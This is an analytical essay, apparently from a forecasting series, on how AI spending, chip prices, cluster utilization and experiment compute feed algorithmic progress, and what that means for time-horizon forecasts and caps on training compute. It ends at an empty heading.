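DeepSeek trained V3 with about a tenth of the compute of comparable models, and R1, a reasoning model built on it, became famous in January 2025. Investors briefly worried that AI companies would need fewer chips, and Nvidia's share price fell 17% on 27 January. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, invoked the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases total use of it. Epoch AI agreed with his conclusion but not with the analogy, because in energy markets greater efficiency usually does reduce total use.

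Spending then rose. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined capital expenditure of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% on a year earlier. The four companies expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, nearly three times the 2024 total of about $250 billion. In January they planned to spend a little over $640 billion. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion in October, but it blamed late deliveries of capacity.

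These figures rule out the prediction that gains like DeepSeek's would soon shrink the market for chips. They are much weaker evidence that the gains caused the growth, because coding agents became useful during the same period and the companies were competing with one another. Some of the increase also paid for more expensive memory and servers, so the dollar figures overstate the growth in compute.

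Direct estimates of the elasticity are lower than the boom might suggest. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can access hundreds of models. Several companies often sell the same open-weight model at different prices, so comparing their sales holds the model's quality fixed. This comparison gives elasticities of 1.08 and 1.11, but much of that response comes from customers switching sellers, so the elasticity for the whole market must be smaller. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the Jevons paradox probably doesn't operate in the short run.

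*State of AI* (2026) finds an even weaker relationship, in which a 10% lower price goes with only 0.5–0.7% more use. But it compares different models, and good models tend to be both expensive and popular, which hides the effect of price. Demirer and colleagues get an elasticity of only 0.55 when they don't control for which model is used.

Discounts in the summer of 2026 had much larger effects. OpenAI offered two of its GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, at half price through OpenRouter from 27 July to 14 August. It also cut their list prices on 30 July, so customers paid about 60% less for Terra and 90% less for Luna. According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, daily use rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna. Despite the lower prices, spending on Terra more than doubled and spending on Luna rose by nearly 40%.

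These figures are not elasticities for AI as a whole. About three quarters of the two models' gain in market share came from other companies' models. The half-price offer applied only on OpenRouter, so some customers may also have switched from buying directly from OpenAI. Both models were less than three weeks old when the discounts began, and their use was probably growing anyway. In the six days after the offer ended, the price was twice as high as during it, yet customers used the models 38% more, an increase that the price change cannot explain.

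AI companies also have to pass efficiency gains on to customers before customers can respond to them. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributes the list-price cuts to more efficient serving, while Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) also mentions pressure from cheap Chinese models. With less competition, OpenAI might have kept more of the savings.

Demand probably responds more strongly to lower prices in the long run. Demirer and colleagues find that the lowest price of a model as good as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years, yet the average price customers paid per token hardly changed during 2025 because they chose better models instead of lower bills. They also used far more tokens, and one estimate is that companies' spending on direct access to models rose from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion in the first half of 2025. Some of that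 growth came from new customers, but gaining new customers is part of how a market responds to lower prices.

The long-run elasticity is therefore probably above one at present, though nobody has measured it well. The evidence doesn't rule out either 1.1 or 1.5, and the difference matters a great deal to a forecaster. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year and training budgets respond to the gains as customers do, an elasticity of 1.1 would raise spending by 12% a year, a small part of the 3.5-fold yearly growth in the cost of frontier training runs. An elasticity of 1.5 would raise spending by 73% a year, or 44% of that growth on a logarithmic scale.

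### How large orders change chip prices

Companies can't buy chips faster than factories can make them. If the world's output of AI chips is fixed for the next year, extra spending only determines who gets the chips and how much they pay. Over several years, high prices pay for new factories and designs, which should bring prices down again.

In the third quarter of fiscal 2027, Nvidia's customers paid about four times what its products cost to make. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing, reports a gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, of 74.8%. Data centre revenue grew 110% in a year, to $107.6 billion for the quarter. Nvidia expected a margin of 71–72% in the next quarter, which suggests that its costs were rising faster than its prices.

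Memory was a large part of the problem. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that contract prices for two common types of memory were on track to reach about four and five times their year-earlier levels in the first quarter of 2026. Server makers raised their prices by more than their own costs had risen. Some companies that rent out chips then delayed or abandoned new data centres, which made the shortage worse. Others bought early because they expected prices to rise further.

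Rental prices reacted within months. The price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose 38%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Most people in the industry had expected it to fall as the newer Blackwell chips arrived. If price-performance had followed its trend of 1.49-fold growth a year, renters would have got 18% more computation per dollar after those five months. H100 renters got 28% less, so a forecaster who relied on the trend would have overestimated the computation they got per dollar by a factor of 1.6.

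Later figures suggest that the shortage lasted. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracks advertised prices for chips rented without a long contract. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median for chips released from 2020 to 2023, including the H100, rose from $1.35 to $1.60 an hour. The median for newer chips rose from $2.12 to $5.45, but that group gained faster models over the period, so the two medians aren't prices for the same compute. Prices for the oldest chips fell from $1.77 to $1.06.

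These price swings affect the largest developers less. SemiAnalysis notes that AI companies usually reserve big clusters for four or five years, so a jump in the one-year price mostly affects smaller customers and anyone who suddenly needs more. A single company's training budget has little effect on the world price of chips, which responds to spending mainly when the whole industry changes its plans at once.

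There is less evidence for the second half of the cycle, in which high spending eventually lowers prices. Nvidia's purchase commitments to its suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, which gives suppliers good reason to expand. After the previous shortage, in 2023 and 2024, rental companies had spare chips and competed on price. Epoch AI's chip trend looks similar, with price-performance rising slowly until mid-2024 and quickly after that. But Blackwell arrived at the same time, and Nvidia might have designed it just as quickly with fewer orders.

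Relief from high prices may also take a while. The research firm TrendForce forecasts that server memory prices will keep rising through the second half of 2027, according to Akash Network, a marketplace for rented computing that has a stake in the subject.

### Why larger clusters waste more of their compute

FLOP per dollar can mean what a chip could do at full speed or what it actually does in training. Separating the two gives

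compute = spending × price-performance × utilization

where price-performance uses the chip's peak speed and utilization is the share of that peak that goes into training the model. Utilization depends on spending because a bigger budget usually pays for a bigger cluster.

When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, it reported utilization of 43% on 8,192 H100s and 41% on 16,384, with the same amount of text in each training step. If utilization kept falling at that rate, ten times as many chips would lower it by about 15%. This estimate rests on a single comparison of rounded percentages, which are consistent with a loss of anywhere from 8% to 21%.

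Larger clusters also fail more often. Meta's run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, but still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. A cluster ten times larger with equally reliable chips would be interrupted about every 19 minutes. If each interruption wasted as much time as in Meta's run, training could hardly make progress, so engineers have to speed up recovery as clusters grow.

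Communication is harder to fix. Suppose each chip multiplies square grids of numbers and exchanges the results with other chips. If a developer divides the same work among eight times as many chips, the sides of each chip's grids halve. Each chip then does an eighth as much arithmetic but exchanges a quarter as much data. Once communication is the bottleneck, eight times the chips therefore do the job only four times as fast. Utilization halves, falling in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of chips.

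Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, modelled this by searching for the best way to split a three-month training run across a cluster. On H100s, utilization stays close to that of a single chip for training runs of up to about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP with dense models and 7 × 10²⁸ with mixture-of-experts models. A100s do slightly better on dense models, with a limit of 3 × 10²⁸, because the H100's links improved less than its arithmetic speed.

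A second limit comes from delays that adding chips can't remove. Each training step must pass through the model's layers in order, forwards and then backwards. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume 100 blocks of layers, four consecutive operations per block and a delay of at least 9 microseconds per operation, so a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. At most about 2.2 billion steps fit in three months, which allows training on about 9 × 10¹⁵ tokens at 4 million tokens a step. With Chinchilla's ratio of training text to model size, the largest run that can finish in that time uses about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

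Both limits are very uncertain because they depend on the square of the number of tokens in a step. Developers can process more tokens per step, but beyond some point the extra tokens barely improve it. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that this point rises with the sixth root of training compute. DeepSeek's researchers found something closer to the cube root, which would raise the first limit from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP. The model also ignores chip failures, which makes its results somewhat optimistic.

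In 2024, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed servers in which fast links join eight chips, but Nvidia's newer systems join 72. If fast links joined every chip in the cluster, the first limit for dense models would rise to 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The real improvement is probably smaller, because 72 chips are a tiny part of a large cluster and newer chips also need data faster.

Even the original limit is at least 200 times the compute behind most of Anthropic's 2026 models. A run of that size would cost at least $20 billion at the H100 rental price Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use, $3.50 an hour. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year from Grok 4's compute, they would reach the limit in late 2027. A forecaster can treat utilization as constant for runs well below 10²⁸ FLOP, provided engineers keep failures under control.

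### What ten times the money buys

Elasticities put these effects on a common scale. Suppose FLOP per dollar falls by about 0.1% for every 1% increase in spending, an elasticity of −0.1. Compute is then proportional to spending to the power 0.9. Spending ten times as much buys 10^0.9 ≈ 7.9 times the compute, because each dollar buys 21% less.

If price-performance and utilization both depend on spending, their elasticities add. Meta's two clusters imply an elasticity of about −0.07 for utilization. Combined with −0.1 for price-performance, this means ten times the money buys 6.8 times the compute.

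| Case | Elasticity of FLOP per dollar | Compute from ten times the money |
|---|---|---|
| One company expands, well below the communication limit | about 0 | 10× |
| Illustrative price effect | −0.1 | 7.9× |
| The same, with Meta's fall in utilization | −0.17 | 6.8× |
| Cluster limited by communication | −0.33 | 4.6× |
| Industry spending rises while chip output is fixed | −1 | 1× |
| Cluster limited by delays | −1 | 1× |

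The figure of −0.1 is only an example. Nobody has a good estimate for the whole industry, and the value depends on how much time suppliers have to respond. It could be close to −1 for an unexpected surge in orders over a few months, and close to zero or even positive over a decade.

A small elasticity adds little error to a forecast in which spending keeps growing at its past rate, because the measured chip trend already includes the effect of past spending on prices. The effect would be modest even if spending growth changed sharply. If it slowed from 3.5-fold to twofold a year, an elasticity of −0.1 would raise the growth of FLOP per dollar from 1.49-fold to about 1.58-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, this would offset a tenth of the lost spending growth.

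## How compute feeds algorithmic research

AI companies use most of their research and development compute for work other than the final training runs of the models they release. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went to those runs. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and basic research. If those experiments produce better algorithms, spending and algorithmic progress are linked even for methods that work equally well at every scale.

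### Telling discoveries from scale

Algorithmic efficiency can rise with a company's compute budget because a known method, such as the Transformer, improves efficiency more in larger training runs, or because the company can run more experiments and find new methods.

Timing is one way to tell them apart. A larger run increases the gain from a known method as soon as training finishes. Discoveries take longer, because researchers have to run the experiments, combine the results and wait for a training run that uses them. If efficiency rises a year after experiment compute does, discovery is the likelier cause. But the lag can vary a lot. According to gw, two years of improvements at OpenAI reached a large model only in early 2026, and bigger training runs followed within months. Someone looking only at the released models could easily attribute gains from the earlier experiments to scale.

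Another test is to compare small developers with large companies, since small developers can use a new method that works at every scale but not an advantage that appears only in huge runs. This comparison is less informative than it used to be, because companies keep many methods secret and small developers may not know them. It would be better to train small models of the same size on the same data, using one company's recipes from two different years. Any improvement must then come from a discovery, because neither the data nor the size of the run has changed.

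Training compute and total research and development compute occasionally move in opposite directions. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, while OpenAI's total spending on research and development compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5 was the stronger model on most tests, which a larger training run can't explain. This is only weak evidence for discovery, because OpenAI had already introduced reasoning models the year before, and nobody outside the company knows how much of the extra $4 billion contributed to GPT-5.

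### The ideas-production model

Whitfill and colleagues model discovery with an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for research in general:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, t is time in years, and dA/dt is the rate at which A rises. E is experiment compute in FLOP. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to".

The exponent λ gives the immediate return to more experiments. If λ is 0.8, doubling E makes A rise 1.74 times as fast. It doesn't rise twice as fast, perhaps because teams that run more experiments at once duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β describes how much harder ideas become to find. Dividing both sides by A gives its growth rate, g_A:

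g_A ∝ A^(−β) × E^λ

If β is 1, then each doubling of A halves the growth rate that a given amount of experiment compute can produce.

Now suppose E grows at a steady rate g_E, measured on a logarithmic scale. For g_A to stay constant, the growth of E^λ has to offset the decline of A^(−β) exactly. That requires λ × g_E = β × g_A, or

g_A = (λ/β) × g_E.

If experiment compute, E, grows by some factor each year, the level of algorithms, A, grows by that factor raised to the power λ/β. If λ/β is 0.8 and experiment compute grows fourfold a year, algorithms improve about 3.0-fold a year (4^0.8). If compute grows only twofold, they improve about 1.7-fold (2^0.8).

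Algorithmic growth falls gradually to the lower rate. The gap between the current rate and the new steady rate halves in roughly 0.69/(λ × g_E) years, so the speed of the adjustment depends on λ itself and not just on λ/β. The table shows how much A grows each year after compute growth falls from fourfold to twofold, for two pairs of exponents with the same ratio.

| Exponents | Before | First year | Second year | Eventually |
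|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.8, β = 1 | 3.0× | 2.5× | 2.0× | 1.7× |
| λ = 0.4, β = 0.5 | 3.0× | 2.7× | 2.3× | 1.7× |

Whitfill and colleagues say the adjustment takes months and ignore it. Ignoring it is reasonable if λ is close to one and compute is growing quickly, but with the lower exponents, a forecaster could observe the trend for two years and still underestimate how much algorithmic progress depends on experiments.

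### Where the ratio comes from

Researchers usually estimate λ/β by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. If efficiency triples while compute quadruples, the ratio is ln 3 / ln 4 ≈ 0.79, close to the 0.8 in the example. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gets a ratio of 1 in the same way, by assuming that efficiency and research inputs both triple each year. This method gives the right answer only if the growth in inputs caused the growth in efficiency, which is disputed. Nobody has measured λ/β by changing a company's experiment compute and observing the effect on its algorithms.

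It can also count gains from scale as discoveries. The same paper summarises Gundlach and colleagues as finding progress of 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If the small-scale figure is the better measure of discovery, compute growth of fourfold a year implies a ratio of 0.29. If compute grew only twofold a year, discoveries would then bring gains of only about 1.2-fold a year. In the long run, the largest developers would see much the same slowdown with either ratio, because gains from scale also arrive more slowly when training runs grow more slowly. The slowdown would be very different for small developers, who benefit only from the discoveries.

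To add researchers, L, to the equation, Whitfill and colleagues replace E with E^(1−α) × L^α. The growth rate of algorithms becomes

g_A = (λ/β) × [(1−α) × g_E + α × g_L]

where α is labour's share and g_L is the growth rate of the number of researchers. They set λ/β to 0.95 and α to 0.67, and they take OpenAI's staff to grow 1.6-fold a year. With these numbers, slowing compute growth from fourfold to twofold lowers algorithmic growth from 2.1-fold to 1.7-fold.

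However, they seem to have swapped the shares. In the estimate they cite, 0.67 is compute's share, not labour's, which agrees better with Cottier and colleagues' finding that staff account for about a third of the cost of developing a model. With α at 0.33, the same slowdown in compute lowers algorithmic growth from 2.8-fold to 1.8-fold. This correction roughly doubles the effect of compute on research on a logarithmic scale.

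### What past innovations cost

One view is that algorithmic progress comes mostly from growth in compute, because researchers have plenty of ideas but lack the compute to find out which ones work. Versions of the shortcut connections used in today's networks date from the late 1980s, but they became standard only after 2015, when researchers could train networks deep enough to need them. If compute stopped growing, the argument goes, algorithmic progress would soon stall too.

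Critics of this view accept that research needs experiments but think most of the useful ones are small. They argue that researchers run many small jobs, extrapolate from the results, and usually have a good idea of how a method will perform before they try it in a large run. If they are right, a ban on very large training runs would barely slow the search for better algorithms.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) provides the best data on how much compute algorithmic research uses. Barnett listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, then added up the compute for the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. The experiments for the Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips, less than a thousandth of the compute later used to train GPT-3.

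About half of the innovations could have been developed with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or with no more than eight H100s. Nine of the 36 needed hardly any FLOP because they perform the same calculation more efficiently, so researchers can check the result without training a whole model. But some of these nine need many chips. ZeRO, a method for spreading training across a cluster, used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

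Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. That is convincing for the first demonstration of an idea. But the figures leave out failed experiments, which may have used far more compute than the successful ones, and most of the later work that showed the innovations held up in large models. The figures also give a minor improvement the same weight as the Transformer. On the other hand, researchers with less compute would have used it more carefully, so some of the innovations that took a lot of compute might have been possible with less.

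The compute used to develop each algorithmic innovation grew 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4), excluding innovations that used almost none. Chip performance per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more. If the trend continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP, well above the compute limits under which half of past innovations would still have been possible. People with bigger clusters tend to run bigger experiments, so the trend doesn't prove that research now needs this much compute.

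DeepSeek had fewer chips than the leading American companies, yet Barnett traces five of the 17 innovations listed for DeepSeek-V3 to the company's own researchers. That count may overstate DeepSeek's contribution, since companies like to cite their own work, but it still shows that a developer can invent useful methods without having the most compute.

### When small experiments mislead

Small experiments save little if their results don't carry over to large models. Developers evidently don't trust them completely, since they also pay for what Epoch AI calls derisking runs, experimental runs that prepare for the final one. In a note on AI agents' ability to improve algorithms, METR (2026) warns that a company may be unable to measure accurately how well a pretraining method performs on frontier models until it has spent millions of dollars on training. METR expects other work, including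 improvements to post-training and to the way models serve users, to be much cheaper to check.

OpenAI's trouble with pretraining is consistent with this. If gw is right, the company wasn't short of ideas, so more small experiments might not have solved the problem.

If useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the models they are meant to improve, then research needs more compute as models grow. A company whose experiment compute and training compute both grow fourfold a year can run no more near-frontier experiments than before. It could run more if it stopped enlarging its models, so a limit on the size of final training runs could make this research easier.

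### Replacing experiments with researchers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily research labour can replace compute. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will use σ% more compute per researcher.

When σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, so enough extra researchers can make up for a lack of compute. When it is below 1, they are complements, and research effort reaches a ceiling no matter how many researchers a company adds. The table shows research effort relative to its starting level as labour increases and compute stays fixed, assuming both inputs start out equally important.

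| σ | 10× the labour | 100× the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6× | 35× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 10× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× |
| 0 | 1× | 1× |

Whitfill and Wu used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In one of their two versions of the model, research depends on labour and on the number of FLOP available for experiments. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and companies increased their compute per researcher by an even larger factor. This gives an estimated σ of 2.58, which means labour and compute are strong substitutes in this version.

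The other version replaces FLOP with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, calculated as research compute divided by training compute. Each experiment costs more as models grow, even though each FLOP gets cheaper. The estimate of σ is then −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

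I would put little weight on either number. Companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. It also puts training compute on both sides of the regression, as a control and, divided by three, as part of the quantity to be explained. The model explains 98% of the variation mostly because of this overlap.

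Using the wrong ratio would not affect the estimates if the true ratio were constant, but both estimates could be far off if it changed over the decade. The error in the ratio may be large, since Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's spending implies nine times as much compute for other research and development as for final training runs. Some of the difference probably arises because the news report counted many experimental runs as training.

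The evidence for substitution also depends on how the price of compute is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculate it differently, σ falls from 2.58 to 0.89. They call this result qualitatively similar, but a σ below 1 indicates complements rather than substitutes.

Barnett's data suggest an answer between the two versions. The compute behind published innovations grew 2.5-fold a year, while the training compute of leading models grew four- to fivefold. On a logarithmic scale, the first grew about 60% as fast as the second. If the size of an experiment reflects what researchers need, their experiments have to grow along with frontier training runs, but more slowly.

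### Cheap discoveries and automated researchers

The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100s, shows how much people can achieve with very small experiments. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. At a rental price of $2.35 per chip-hour, one run at the final speed costs about 45 cents. The contest also produced the Muon optimiser, which developers later used to train the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

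METR (2026) classified the records by where their ideas came from. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted ideas contributed a factor of 3.0, and ideas invented for the contest contributed a factor of 1.6. On a logarithmic scale, the inventions account for only about 14% of the progress. Much of the rest depended on research that others had already funded, some of it done at companies with a great deal of compute.

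The share of invented ideas rose as contributors caught up with existing research, from one of the first 20 records to a third of those after January 2025. But the list of records omits failed ideas, and METR warns that tricks for a model with 124 million parameters may not help one a thousand times larger. Researchers needed far more compute to find out that Muon works in large models.

Better researchers might need fewer experiments, because they could choose more promising ideas, stop bad runs earlier and extrapolate more accurately from small models. Whitfill and Wu include a factor for extrapolation in their near-frontier version, but they hold it constant. If automated researchers could learn the same from experiments a tenth of the size, it would be like having ten times the research compute. That would make up for about a year and a half of growth in the size of training runs.

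The agents METR tested in its July 2026 note didn't economise in this way. METR had them continue the speedrun from a record set in March. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most attempts, partly because METR's set-up gave the agents constant access to four servers of H100s. The best models tested, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made real improvements, but they were better value than human contributors only on budgets of up to about $3,000. Beyond that, more spending brought little progress.

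Compute doesn't seem to have been the limit here, since the agents could have kept running experiments. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to robots that can pick only the low-hanging apples. Once those are gone, adding more robots doesn't help. Both companies have since released stronger models, which may be able to find improvements that these agents couldn't.

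Automated researchers also run on compute. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Chips running these models can't run experiments at the same time. A company that replaces human researchers with AI must therefore divide one supply of compute between thinking of ideas and testing them, so a limit on chips would restrict both.

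Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham write in a METR note (2026) that a shortage of experiments could stop an acceleration in AI research, but that the evidence for this isn't overwhelming. In a paper with seven other economists, they call the existing estimates of substitution between labour and compute inconclusive and propose that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of each. Replacing the human labour with AI labour would make the trial cheaper. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

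## What linked factors do to forecasts

If compute keeps growing at its past rate, a forecaster can ignore the links between spending, chips and algorithms and lose very little accuracy. The links matter when compute growth slows, governments cap training runs, or AI takes over the research. They also affect how wide the forecast's range should be.

### If compute growth slows

The best worked example uses METR's time horizon, which measures AI ability by the length of task an agent can complete with a given reliability. A task's length is the time a human expert would need to do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives horizons at 50% and 80% reliability, based on more than a hundred software tasks. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed half the time on two-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is shorter because it succeeds more often on shorter tasks.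 According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and reached about 110 minutes with OpenAI's o3.

Whitfill and colleagues projected AI's time horizon, the length of tasks it can complete at a given reliability, using OpenAI's planned compute, which grows more slowly from about 2028. If the horizon kept growing at its past rate despite the slowdown, it would reach one month at 50% reliability in 2029. In their linked model, it reaches one month in 2033. At 80% reliability, the slowdown delays the one-month horizon by seven years.

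The projection uses a simple rule:

future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth / past compute growth)

with all growth measured on a logarithmic scale. If compute growth halves, horizons double every 14 months instead of every seven. The delay is longer at 80% reliability because the 80% horizon trails the 50% one, so more of its remaining doublings fall after the slowdown.

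Most of the four-year gap between 2029 and 2033 comes from assuming that algorithmic progress slows along with compute. The rest comes from the compute slowdown itself, which a forecaster using independent trends would also include but the 2029 date leaves out. The estimates in the same paper imply that algorithms supplied about half of past growth in effective compute. Suppose that, at the old pace, AI would have reached the one-month horizon a year and a half after the slowdown began. Taking five and a half years instead means moving at 27% of the old pace. If compute alone had slowed that much, the overall pace would have been 64% of the old one and the delay about ten months, so independent trends give a date of around 2030.

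Part of that assumption is that horizons follow a power law in effective compute. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where models with ten times the compute had horizons about 2.8 times as long. A single slope explains 91% of the variation within the families, or 95% after correcting for the fact that Llama models of different sizes trained on the same text. The largest models still fall slightly below the line. When the team fitted a curve that bends, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon at 50% reliability grew from two years to seven.

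The model also keeps training and experiment compute in fixed proportion. In the model, FLOP per dollar improves at its old rate regardless of spending, so even this linked forecast treats the chip trend as independent.

The paper's most disputable assumption is that only experiment compute limits algorithmic research. If so, adding researchers, whether people or AI systems, makes no difference, and AI can't speed up its own development without more compute. The paper acknowledges that this assumption rules out a software-only takeoff, and it limits its forecast to the period before one begins.

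### Progress in 2025 with little extra training compute

Horizons have grown faster since 2024 than the seven-month doubling trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 50% horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The seven-month trend would have given 6.4 hours for Opus 4.6. That model's 95% interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so this comparison alone proves little. Epoch AI provides better evidence from a longer record, finding that METR's horizons, Epoch's own capabilities index and an index of mathematics tests all improve two to three times as fast among reasoning models as among earlier ones.

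Compute growth did not speed up to match the faster growth in time horizons. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post written partly in reply to Whitfill's team, considers two years in which horizons double every 3.5 months. Horizons end up about ten times longer than under the old trend, while compute costs rise no faster than before. The post concludes that AI capabilities depend less on compute than people had believed. Anson Ho of Epoch AI similarly observes that training compute hardly grew in the year to February 2026 while capabilities kept improving.

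This is good evidence against the strongest kind of link. If efficiency rose only because training runs got larger, it should have nearly stopped rising that year.

The speed-up is much weaker evidence against the idea that more compute improves algorithms by allowing more experiments. OpenAI's total research and development compute was on course to nearly double in 2025, so its researchers had more experiments to learn from even if final training runs stayed the same size. Companies also moved compute into reinforcement learning, which started with a small share of the budget and can grow this way only until it takes up most of it. The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI found no acceleration on a fourth measure, WeirdML V2, which gives models five attempts to write working code without outside tools, but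 that record has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

On the faster trend, 2033 looks late for the one-month horizon. A working month is about 167 hours, or 3.8 doublings from Opus 4.6's 12 hours. Models would reach that horizon in spring 2028 if horizons double every seven months, or in early 2027 if they double every 3.5 months. OpenAI's planned slowdown would barely have begun by then, so it could hardly delay the milestone in either a linked or an independent forecast. The effect of a slowdown on longer tasks is untested because total compute has not yet slowed.

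Problems with the measure can shift these dates as much as the choice of model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, and some of the acceleration in 2024 may reflect models passing through this range. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, finds that different treatments of the human task times change the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the newest models are also getting harder to measure.

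Benchmark tasks may be the larger problem. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons estimated from benchmarks with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the benchmark-based estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If horizons double every seven months, a 33-fold gap equals about three years of growth, roughly as much as linking algorithms to compute adds to the 2033 forecast.

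### If governments cap training compute

How long a cap on training runs will hold depends on how fast algorithms improve at fixed compute. Forethought compares a 21,400-fold gain along the historical path with a 155-fold gain at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so holding compute fixed removes about half the gain on a logarithmic scale. Forethought spreads the two gains over the eight years from 2017 to 2025, which gives doubling times of about seven and 13 months. The underlying study covers 11 years, and over that period the doubling times are about nine and 18 months.

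Both numbers come from an earlier version of the study by Gundlach and colleagues. In the current version, the estimated total gain is 3,360-fold, and the fitted curves imply a gain of between 100- and 200-fold at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The rate at fixed compute therefore stays near 1.6-fold a year, while the rate along the historical path drops from 2.5-fold to 2.1-fold. On a log scale, the gain at fixed compute is now about 60% of the total gain.

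Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train today, and a treaty caps training runs at 10²⁴. The cap no longer rules out that ability once the compute needed to train it has fallen a thousandfold.

| Fall in required compute per year | Where the rate comes from | Years until the cap fails |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | The draft treaty that proposes the 10²⁴ limit | 6.3 |
| 2.5× | Earlier Gundlach study, historical path | 7.5 |
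| 1.9× | Patel and Han, better data and recipes at 10¹⁹ FLOP | 11 |
| 1.6× | Earlier Gundlach study, fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP | 15 |

The lowest rate is probably too low for this purpose. It leaves out post-training and better data, and a method whose advantage grows with scale helps more at 10²⁴ FLOP than at 10¹⁸. But nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer, and nobody knows whether researchers will make another change as large. The cap would probably last longer than the treaty's drafters expect, but the evidence is too weak to show whether it would last eight years or 15.

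The answer also depends on what the treaty restricts. A limit on the size of each training run would leave companies free to use their spare chips for experiments, and give them a strong incentive to look for methods that work well just under the limit. A freeze on all AI compute would also slow the search for better methods. In either case, a developer could train a small model on text from an existing larger one, and a limit that counts only the small model's compute would not account for the larger model's contribution.

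Forethought concludes that a cap on training runs has less need for a supporting ban on algorithmic research. The drafters describe such bans as normally a bad idea. Some need remains, however, because even the lowest rate in the table eventually makes a fixed limit ineffective.

Slowing algorithmic progress while compute grows looks harder if algorithmic gains depend on scale. *AI 2040*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, would do this, letting training runs grow from 10²⁶ FLOP now to 10³² in 2035. Suppose a new method's scaling curve is steeper than the modern Transformer's by as much as the Transformer's is steeper than the LSTM's. If the method gives no benefit at 10²⁶ FLOP, it gives a 190-fold gain at 10³². Forethought argues that such a method would also become easier to notice as compute grew, because even a badly built version would beat a well-tuned rival. A forecaster who multiplied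 a slowed algorithmic trend by a rising compute trend would miss both effects.

### When small developers catch up

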